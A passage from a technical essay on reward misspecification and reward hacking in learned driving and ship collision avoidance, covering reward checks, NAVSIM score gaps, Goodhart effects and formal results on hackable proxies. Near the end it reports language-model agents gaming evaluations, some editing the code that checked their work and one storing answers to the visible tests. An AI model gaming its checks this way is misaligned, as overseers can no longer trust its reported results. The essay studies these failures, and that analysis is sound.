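The headway term discourages tailgating, since dropping back from 0.5 to 1.26 seconds raises the car's reward by 0.59 per step. But the term was built to measure efficiency, and it peaks at 1.26 seconds because that was the most common headway in rush-hour traffic. The reward is about the same at half a second as at three seconds. It is also higher at 1 second than at 2, although some American driver training programmes consider it hard to follow safely at less than 2 seconds, and Swedish police use 1 second as the threshold for a fine.

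The third term penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. All three terms have a weight of 1, but they don't have equal influence. A jerk of 10 metres per second cubed, at the edge of the human drivers' range, subtracts only 0.03 from the reward.

The trained car always kept a headway between 1 and 2 seconds, so it did not tailgate. Its TTC fell below 5 seconds in about 8 percent of encounters, compared with 35 percent for the human drivers. This is an improvement by that measure, although the reward penalised nearly the same thing. The average reward reached 0.64, close to the most that the headway term can give. The car had therefore mainly learned to match the most common headway among Californian commuters, and the TTC term rarely applied. The simulator also changed the car's acceleration instantly, without the delay of a human driver or a real brake, so the training couldn't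 show how much headway a real car needs.

### Crashing, staying parked and arriving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on learned driving. They worked out the full reward for ten of the papers, mostly by writing to the researchers. They also proposed eight checks for rewards, all of which a designer can run without training an agent, except the check for loopholes.

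| Check | Sign of a problem | Papers with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | reward for a way of driving, not for an outcome | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | a crash scores higher than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | the reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | trained cars behave badly in a way the reward encourages | 1 known case |
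| Missing attribute | something people care about is absent | not counted |
| Redundant attribute | two terms measure the same outcome | not counted |
| Trial and error | designers adjusted the reward until the car drove well | 8 of 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | the paper omits part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four checks as a fault and failing any of the others as a warning. Shaping was common because it speeds up learning. Designers rewarded cars for staying near the middle of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The dense risk penalties used for ships would also fail the check for shaping, because they penalize being close to another ship, which is not itself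 the harm.

For the second and third checks, the researchers compared a drive in which the car crashes halfway to its destination, one in which it never leaves its parking space, and one in which it arrives safely. They added up each drive's rewards without a discount. The next table shows the results for the reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a 2018 reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing intersections, and the reward in LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds.

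| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point for every metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues, a crash that wrecks the car subtracts 0.00002 points for damage, equivalent to 0.02 millimetres of progress. Leaving the lane subtracts another 2 points. A car that drives 500 metres and crashes therefore scores far higher than one that stays parked. The crashed car still scores lower than one that arrives, so an agent that can finish the route without crashing has a reason to do so. The reward fails when the safe choice is to wait or not to set out.

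The other two rewards get the order right, but they tolerate a great many crashes. Isele and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.01 points per step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for arriving. A successful crossing takes about 20 steps, which leaves 0.8. A parked car runs out of time after 100 steps and scores −1. A car that crashes after 10 steps scores −10.1. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

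$$\frac{\text{arrivals}}{\text{crashes}} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{parked}}} = \frac{-1+10.1}{0.8+1} = 5.06$$

where *G* is the total reward for each drive. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on every seventh trip. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is one crash every 130 metres or so, and the break-even point is 111 metres. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ratio would rise only from 5 to about 7.

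LeTS-Drive has the strictest of the nine rewards, with a break-even point of 1.02 kilometres per crash. (The paper's figure of −516 for a LeTS-Drive crash omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty, but the 1.02 kilometres is based on the full penalty.) By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 go about 2,000 times as far between crashes. One of the nine rewards comes from a racing game and shouldn't be held to this standard, but the other eight were meant for ordinary driving.

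The same test works for ships. In *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control*, the reward for one arrival offsets the penalty for one collision, if we count only the rewards for arriving, colliding and running out of time.

A designer could raise the collision penalty. Isele and colleagues would have to raise theirs from 10 points to roughly 180,000 to require even the drunk teenager's safety record. With a penalty that large, an agent that still drives badly might correctly learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this objection and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves, or starting from a policy that already drives well.

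They found no spectacular loopholes in these papers and suspect that trial and error had removed them before publication, as may also have happened with the ships. They mention one mild case, in which a racing car kept to the middle of the track because its reward was higher there, although the fastest line often runs elsewhere.

### How the NAVSIM scores work

Many recent planners use a benchmark score as their reward. NAVSIM, introduced in 2024, contains recorded scenes from real traffic. The planner gets camera images and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A program then simulates a car that follows this path while all the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the original score, called PDMS, as

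$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. Either can reduce the whole score to zero, though hitting a stationary object only halves it. The others are progress along the route (EP), a safe time-to-collision (TTC) and comfort (C). The extended score, EPDMS, adds two more conditions that can zero the score and changes the average:

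$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

DDC measures whether the car drives in the right direction, TLC whether it obeys traffic lights, and LK whether it keeps to its lane. HC and EC measure comfort, and EC also checks that the planner doesn't keep changing its plan. The extended score doesn't penalize a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too. A harder version of the test, described in *CLOVER* (2026), adds a second stage that scores the planner on prepared follow-up scenes. The program gives the most weight to scenes that start near where the planner's first path ended, then multiplies the results of the two stages.

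Multiplying by the safety terms fixes the worst fault in the older rewards. A crash now scores 0, while a car that safely stands still scores 7/12, or 0.58. But the score can still favour risky driving. If every drive without a crash scored a perfect 1, driving would average more than standing still until 42 percent of drives ended in a crash. With the extended score, the limit is 31 percent. No published planner crashes nearly this often, so the trade-off between the terms matters more. For a planner that already scores around 90, each extra percentage point of collisions lowers PDMS by about 0.9 points, which a gain of just over two points in progress would offset.

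The formula also means that outscoring human drivers doesn't show that a planner drives more safely. *DriveZero* (2026) reports a planner with a PDMS of 95.8, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. The planner was given the exact positions of everything around it, while most other planners work from sensors. According to the sub-scores in *FPD-Drive* (2026), the human drivers got 100 for collisions, for staying on the road and for time-to-collision, and 99.9 for comfort. They got 87.5 for progress, which accounts for almost all of the 5.2 points they lost. A planner can therefore beat them by a full point only by making more progress.

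### More progress and slightly more collisions

*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes ZTRS, a planner trained with EPDMS as the main part of its reward. ZTRS chooses among 16,384 ready-made paths derived from recorded driving. A program can score every path in every training scene beforehand, so the planner learns from all the paths at once and never has to copy what the human driver did in that scene.

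The researchers then tried the reward with only its safety terms, which included time-to-collision and lane keeping, before adding progress and then comfort.

| Terms in the reward | No collision | On the road | TTC | Progress | Consistent plans (EC) | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 63.3 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 83.8 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
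| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 84.1 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

The total rises by 13.3 points, as expected, because the test rewards the same things that the researchers added to the training. But the collision score's shortfall from perfect grows from 1.4 to 2.2 points, equivalent to about 100 more collisions in the 12,000 test scenes. The third planner may well be the best of the three, since a car that barely moves is not useful, but the totals alone don't show that it also hits things more often.

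Li and colleagues found another weakness when they left out an extra penalty for switching plans. The planner then kept switching, because many paths in a scene score almost equally well, and its consistency score was 53.8 instead of 77.2. A version that learned to copy the single best-scoring path in each scene did even worse, with an EPDMS of 76.7, compared with 86.2 for a version that copied the human driver.

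Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *RefineDrive* by starting each run from the same partly trained planner. They continued its training with either PDMS or their own reward, which scores any safe path above any unsafe one and counts progress only for safe paths.

| Reward | No collision | On the road | TTC | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
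| PDMS | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Safe paths first | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

Training on PDMS raised the score by 2.5 points. By the formula, extra progress added about 2.1 points and staying on the road about 1.3, while more collisions subtracted roughly 0.5 and shorter times to collision about 0.4. The score thus rewarded trading some safety for progress, although few passengers would choose that trade. It was also unnecessary, since the other reward, in the third row, brought the same progress with no loss on collisions or time-to-collision.

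Both studies observed these changes in trained planners. The losses are small, and neither study reports how much each sub-score varies between training runs. They are also a milder problem than a car that circles for points, because the score did include collisions and the planners accepted some in exchange for progress, at the rate the score's designers had set.

### What the score leaves out

PDMS gives no weight to driving in the right direction. To show the effect of this, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, built 42 pairs of paths that matched in speed, progress and safety, but with one path in each pair on the wrong side of the road. The wrong-way cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic direction. The average difference in score was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

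The researchers made these paths by hand, so the paths show only that the gap exists. To see whether the gap also appears in trained planners, the researchers compared published planners before and after reinforcement learning. The arrows in the table point from the earlier version to the later one, and jitter measures how much the planned path wobbles.

| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS | Right direction | Lane keeping | Jitter (radians) |
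|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 86.3 → 90.5 | 83.4 → 85.4 | 99.3 → 98.2 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 86.9 → 90.3 | 84.2 → 85.9 | 99.4 → 98.9 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 85.2 → 85.5 | 99.4 → 98.5 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 85.4 → 87.3 | 99.6 → 99.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 71.5 → 81.2 | 96.7 → 98.2 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

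PDMS rose for all five planners, but four of them got worse at lane keeping and direction, and their paths wobbled more. On the extended score, which includes direction and lane keeping, the gains of the two ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive shrink by a quarter to a half, and DiffusionDrive's gain almost disappears. This is the clearest observed case in driving of planners improving on their target while getting worse at things it omits.

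NoRD improved on every measure in the table. It started from a much lower level, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, and few of those are likely to wobble. Among the planners that got worse, Qwen-Drive worsened least, and it had an extra reward for staying close to the human driver's path. Five planners are too few to separate these explanations, and DiffusionDrive's two versions differ in more than their training. But the pattern suggests that a planner tied to human paths has fewer ways to exploit the score.

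The wobbling goes unpunished because, before scoring a path, the program simulates a controller that steers the car along it and smooths out most of the wobble. After reinforcement learning, the peak acceleration in the small ReCogDrive planner's paths rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. When Zhu, Qu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive's paths by hand, they removed more than 70 percent of the wobble, but its score changed by less than one point. The comfort term did little to penalise wobble either, because only 0.14 percent of all the paths they tested failed it.

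A planner can find the same gaps without any further training. While the car is driving, a system called TOAD searches for the path with the highest predicted score. When it always took the top candidate, the official PDMS rose, but direction compliance and EPDMS fell. When it searched with a score that included direction, compliance rose slightly.

### Closed-loop tests

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the original NAVSIM test as open-loop, meaning the planner's choices don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the car's decisions affect what it faces throughout the rest of the drive. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA and traffic that reacts to the car.

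Wang and colleagues collected published results for eight planners on both benchmarks. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Progress was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.83. The collision sub-score had a correlation of only 0.45, perhaps because all eight planners already scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it.

The main exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision and time-to-collision scores of the eight. It came third on PDMS but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower Bench2Drive rank to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive they used reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the main score.

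A correlation of 0.90 supports using PDMS to compare planners. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training on PDMS, because the eight planners differ in many ways and the comparison doesn't measure any of them before and after such training. The agreement also weakens among the four planners with the highest PDMS, where first and second place swap on Bench2Drive, as do third and fourth.

ZTRS provides more direct evidence. Li and colleagues tested it without further training on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with 345 scenarios, and compared it with GTRS-Dense, a similar planner that learns partly from human demonstrations. ZTRS did better at all four difficulty levels. The paper gives its overall score as 32.9 in one place and 28.9 in another, but weighting each level by its number of scenarios gives 31.0 for ZTRS and 26.5 for GTRS-Dense. The researchers conclude that ZTRS did not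 simply learn to "hack" its reward.

That conclusion is reasonable but limited. The planner's skill clearly survived when its own decisions began to matter. But as *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains, HUGSIM's score multiplies the same two safety conditions by an average of time-to-collision and comfort, and then by the share of the route completed. The score leaves out direction and lane keeping, so a planner that had learned to neglect them would lose points only if it hit something, left the road or failed to finish.

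Results on nuPlan, another closed-loop benchmark based on recorded traffic, are more mixed. Zhu, Qu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the closed-loop score of a planner called Plan-R1 by 3.4 points when other cars repeated their recorded movements and by 6.7 when they reacted. Its planned paths also wobbled less, though the car's sharpest changes in acceleration became slightly harsher. But when the researchers changed only the way the car carried out its plans in a different simulator, some gains from optimisation turned into losses. If a planner depends on one controller to smooth its paths, another controller may not smooth them as well.

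Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), in *Beyond Policy Support*, compared a planner that copies human drivers with one that also learned from rewards, using the same recorded data. Across six nuPlan tests, the rewards raised the average score in four and lowered it in two. No change was larger than 1.9 points, and the scores varied by about as much between checkpoints. The researchers point to a weakness of learning from recordings, which is that the other cars reacted to the human driver and might not have left room for the planner's new path. When they penalised paths that didn't fit the recorded behaviour of the other cars, the reward-trained planner beat the one that only copied in five of the six tests, by up to 4.7 points.

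*DriveReward* (2026) trains a model to predict PDMS and uses the predictions as the reward, including for a planner in Bench2Drive. This allows training where the exact score is hard to calculate, but the planner can then gain reward from errors in the predictions as well as from gaps in PDMS itself.

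## When optimising a proxy harms the true objective

Reinforcement learning on a driving score made several planners better at what the score measured but worse at what it left out. Theorists have studied when this can happen with any reward, including one built from a risk index. An index can rank every moment of an encounter correctly by danger and still rank whole voyages in the wrong order.

### Four ways to pass a ship

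This example adds collision probabilities to the earlier comparison of a long mild risk with a short severe one. Both the encounter and the probabilities are invented. At each three-second step, the target ship is clear, distant or close. The penalty is again the square root of the risk score. The example omits the discount and the other terms of the tanker's reward.

| Target ship | Risk score | Penalty per step | Chance of collision per step |
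|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Close | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 in 2,000 |

The own ship can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Distant steps | Close steps | Total penalty | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early turn | 300 | 0 | 60 | 0.03% |
| Waiting | 600 | 0 | 120 | 0.06% |
| Close pass | 50 | 40 | 48 | 2.0% |
| Late turn | 100 | 100 | 115 | 5.0% |

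An agent that minimised the penalty would choose the close pass, which is 67 times as likely to end in a collision as the early turn. Even the late turn has a lower total penalty than waiting. The index correctly treats a close ship as worse than a distant one, but as only about 5 times as bad instead of 500. This exploit follows from the example's numbers, and no trained ship has shown it.

### What an unhackable proxy would require

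Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test. Let *J*₁ be a policy's expected return under the proxy and *J*₂ its expected return under the true objective. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ improves the proxy score but makes the real result worse. The early turn and the close pass are one such pair of policies. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

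The obvious fix is to raise the penalty for a close step from 0.95 to 10. The totals become 60 for the early turn, 120 for waiting, 410 for the close pass and 1,020 for the late turn. This ranks the four policies in the same order as their collision chances, so the proxy is now unhackable for these policies.

But the proxy is hackable again if a policy can choose between actions at random. Suppose the agent makes the late turn on 3 percent of voyages and the early turn on the rest. Its average penalty is 89, lower than the 120 for waiting, yet its chance of collision is 0.18 percent, three times that of waiting.

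Skalse and colleagues consider environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent may use any stochastic policy (one that can choose actions at random). They prove that in any such environment, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the second case, a constant reward. A constant risk index would be useless, so a designer who wants this guarantee needs an index that ranks every possible policy correctly.

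The reason is that returns are linear in visit counts. A visit count *F* is the expected number of times that a policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. The expected return is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The reward *R* is fixed, so a policy affects its return only through the counts. If an agent mixes two policies, the counts mix in the same proportion, and so do both returns. As the share of late turns rises from 0 to 100 percent, the average penalty rises linearly from 60 to 1,020 and the collision chance from 0.03 to 5 percent. Waiting has the same penalty as a mix with 6.3 percent late turns and the same collision chance as one with 0.6 percent. Any mix with between 0.6 and 6.3 percent late turns therefore scores better than waiting but is more dangerous.

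The gap closes only if the penalty for a close step is exactly 500 times the penalty for a distant one, which is the ratio of their collision chances. Nobody knows that ratio for real encounters.

This argument uses an agent that picks one policy at the start of each voyage and keeps to it. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents that choose at random at every step.

### Restricting the policies

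A good learning algorithm should not end up with a terrible policy, but Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't help to consider only policies with nearly the best score. Considering only policies that are almost free of randomness doesn't help either. Both sets contain small continuous ranges of policies, and the same theorem applies within each range.

However, for any true objective and any finite set of policies that do not all have the same visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true objective. The set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, is finite if the states and actions are. A tanker that always uses the rudder command with the highest estimated return follows a deterministic policy. But the theorem only shows that a suitable proxy exists, and a designer would still have to find it.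 With three rudder commands and only 100 states, there are 3¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies to rank, and real ship positions are continuous.

Ruling out whole situations can work better. If the own ship were never allowed to let a target ship come close, only the early turn and waiting would remain. The original index ranks those two, and every mix of them, correctly.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if training would never find any of the policies it misranks. It also counts as hackable if it gives an excellent policy a low score, although the result is a missed opportunity rather than a danger.

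### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can fail once someone optimises it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise these failures. The risk-index examples below are all derived or hypothetical.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example with a risk index |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | the measure equals the goal plus some error, and choosing the best score also selects for error | the manoeuvre with the lowest index is usually more dangerous than its score suggests |
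| Extremal | the usual relationship breaks down in unusual conditions | an agent steams beside another ship for hours, where a closest-point formula registers almost nothing |
| Causal | changing the measure doesn't change the goal | a ship turns to move a target ship onto her beam, which lowers the bearing grade but may leave the danger unchanged |
| Adversarial | someone games the measure on purpose | another crew learns that an automatic ship gives way above a certain score, and steers at her to get priority |

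*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus a random error. If the error is normally distributed, the regressional effect is weak. For example, if safety and error are both normal with equal spread, a manoeuvre that looks three units safer than average is still safer, but only by 1.5 units on average.

The result changes if very large errors are common enough. When the error has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The vessel conflict ranking operator also made a very large error, though a systematic one, when it scored head-on meetings as zero. An agent searching for the lowest score could have found a head-on meeting sooner than a safe situation.

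The labels are easy to misuse. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that each one needs evidence of its mechanism, not just a symptom. Larsen and colleagues' early supply ship approached other vessels and was penalised too little for it, but their short description doesn't show which of these effects was responsible.

### Features the index leaves out

Most maritime indices leave out third ships, manoeuvrability or the consequences of a collision. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a proxy covers only some of the features a designer cares about and all the features compete for limited resources.

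For a ship, the limited resource might be sea room. Suppose the own ship is between a target ship and a shoal that are 1,000 metres apart, and the index measures only the distance to the target ship. Suppose also that the designer values both distances, each by its square root, so an extra metre matters more when the distance is short.

| Distance to target ship (metres) | Distance to shoal (metres) | Value to the designer |
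|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 42.4 |
| 500 | 500 | 44.7 |
| 800 | 200 | 42.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 31.6 |

The index improves with each row of the table. The true value rises until the ship is halfway across, then falls, and ends well below where it started, with the ship aground.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, every feature omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum, because the agent could trade any remaining amount for more of a feature the proxy includes. They also give the conditions under which the designer always ends up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, trading one feature for another must eventually stop being worthwhile, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to do great harm.

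Real training stops long before this limit. For example, none of the planners trained on the original NAVSIM score lost six or more points out of 100 on lane keeping, which that score omits. The assumption of competition also doesn't always hold, because an early turn can both increase the distance from the other ship and help its crew understand what is happening.

### Why improvement can turn into harm

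Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why a true objective often improves at first and then gets worse. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The four-policy encounter needs only two coordinates, the number of distant steps and the number of close steps. The four policies are the corners of a four-sided shape, and their mixes fill the inside.

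Each reward can be drawn on this chart as the direction that increases it fastest. With the original penalties, that direction is about 12 degrees from the one that lowers the collision chance fastest. Suppose training starts with an equal mix of all four policies and always moves in the direction that improves the score fastest.

| Stage | Distant steps | Close steps | Penalty | Chance of collision |
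|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 263 | 35 | 86 | 1.8% |
| Path meets the edge | 257 | 7 | 58 | 0.37% |
| End, at the close pass | 50 | 40 | 48 | 2.0% |

While the path is inside the shape, both measures improve because the angle between the two directions is small. The path then reaches the edge between the early turn and the close pass. No available policy lies further in the direction it was moving, so it follows the edge towards the close pass. Along the way, the penalty falls but the collision chance rises.

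Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy harms the true objective in small simulated environments, mostly grids, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. They created proxies by blending a true reward with a random one in different proportions. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. This shows that the effect can occur without an unusually bad proxy, but the percentage isn't an estimate for ships, because designers don't choose risk indices at random.

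They also derive a rule for stopping early. The designer supplies θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true objective. Training stops when the next move satisfies

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta\;|R|$$

where |*R*| is the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the ship example, the gain is 0.97 points per unit of distance inside the shape and 0.05 along the edge. With θ at 12 degrees, the limit is 0.20, so training stops at the edge with a collision chance of 0.37 percent. If the designer were too optimistic and set θ to 2 degrees, training would continue to the close pass.

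The rule prevented every such decline in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It guards against the worst true objective within the angle of the proxy, so it often stops while the actual objective is still improving. It also needs the visit counts, which are hard to estimate for a large simulator, and the angle, which a ship designer has no obvious way to measure.

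### Proxies that work only near ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider Skalse and colleagues' definition too restrictive. In their account, designers choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and finding a measure that tracks the goal under that behaviour. The paper calls this behaviour the base policy. For a ship, it could be how human crews steer in recorded traffic.

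Under their definition, a proxy needs only a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. In the ship example, the close pass has a 2.0 percent chance of collision. If crews used the four policies equally often, their chance would be 1.8 percent, and the close pass would count as hacking. If crews always turned late, it would count as an improvement. Whether a policy counts as hacking therefore depends on the base policy, which is reasonable if the human crew really is the alternative to the agent.

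Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments where researchers already expected reward hacking. In one, a few automated cars help regulate motorway traffic. When people drive normally, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times. The trained cars raised the average speed by stopping on the slip road, so motorway traffic never had to slow down to let anyone in. The next table gives the median true return over five training runs (higher is better).

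| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | not trained |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all five environments, the proxy tracked the true reward under the base policy, but the agent trained on the proxy earned much less true reward than that policy did. These results can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose environments where it does.

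They also prove a limit on the damage. Let Δ*J* be the agent's improvement over the base policy and σ the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The quantity χ² measures how far the agent has moved from the base policy's ordinary behaviour. For each situation and action, the ratio is how often the pair occurs under the agent divided by how often it occurs under the base policy. Averaging this ratio over what the agent does and subtracting 1 gives χ².

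Suppose a risk index has a correlation *r* of 0.8 with real danger in ordinary traffic. If the average ratio is 2, then χ² is 1, and the agent has to improve the index by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any gain in safety. If the average ratio is 26, the agent has to improve it by more than 3 standard deviations. If the agent does something that never occurs in ordinary traffic, there is no guarantee. The bound is the theoretical argument for training methods that keep an agent close to a trusted policy. None of the maritime studies described so far measures *r*, which would be difficult because collisions are rare.

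### Do more capable agents exploit more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic experiments on this question. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. As the networks grew, the true return fell with five of the rewards, and with four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In the traffic task, for example, small networks learned to merge onto the motorway, while larger ones learned to stop and wait.

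Besides size, the actions available to an agent also mattered. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer control over acceleration, it earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. Similarly, engine control could help the tanker avoid looping, but it could also let the tanker speed past other ships to reduce its penalty.

One of the nine rewards was a hand-built risk index that doctors had developed to estimate a diabetic patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The agent used it to choose insulin doses. Larger networks lowered the risk, but they gave more insulin, and the treatment cost more overall even after counting the emergency visits it avoided. Pan and colleagues class this as a failure because their true objective was the expected cost to a patient with little money. A patient who cared only about health might prefer the larger network. The same disagreement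 could arise over a ship that takes very long detours to keep its index low.

In an Atari game, more capable agents did better on the true objective, which was the game score. The proxy rewarded them for keeping a plane alive with as little shooting as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane parked at the start.

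Recent evidence comes mostly from language models that use software tools. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on tasks such as searching logs and training a small model, with shortcuts available. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent.

| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with an exploit | Runs with an exploit, harder tasks |
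|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

The two most successful models had very different exploit rates, and across all 13 models the correlation between success and exploitation is only about 0.26. Training seems to matter more. The two DeepSeek models share the same design and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training was mainly reinforcement learning. Their later training also differs in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

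All 13 models exploited more on the harder tasks, where an honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the easier ones. Thaman concludes that exploits become attractive when they are much simpler than honest work. Some models also edited the code that checked their work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the models of its time too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, but warned that later models might.

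Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found that stronger models exploited the tests less. Coding agents built 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system, and could see tests of each feature. The researchers ran hidden tests that combined the features, and measured the drop in the pass rate. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The drop also grew with the size of the program, and extra attempts didn't reliably remove it.

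The researchers count the whole drop as reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests, but a weak model may also fail the hidden tests because it tried to build a working program and couldn't. The result therefore shows that stronger models produce better programs, but it is weaker evidence that they are less likely to cheat.

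An agent needs a certain ability to find an exploit, and its training affects whether it uses one. In the experiments in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only in models large enough to predict what the evaluator would accept, but safety training could partly suppress it. This explains the results better than the conclusion of a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), that the risk scales directly with capability. A ship agent trained only on a risk penalty has had no separate training against exploits, so Pan and colleagues' results probably apply more closely to it. Nobody has yet repeated them with a maritime index.

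### A hackable proxy can still be useful

Almost every useful reward is hackable in the strict sense, including the rewards used to train the ships that passed their tests. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Four of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues studied did no harm, and the true return never began to fall in about four fifths of the cases that Karwowski and colleagues examined.

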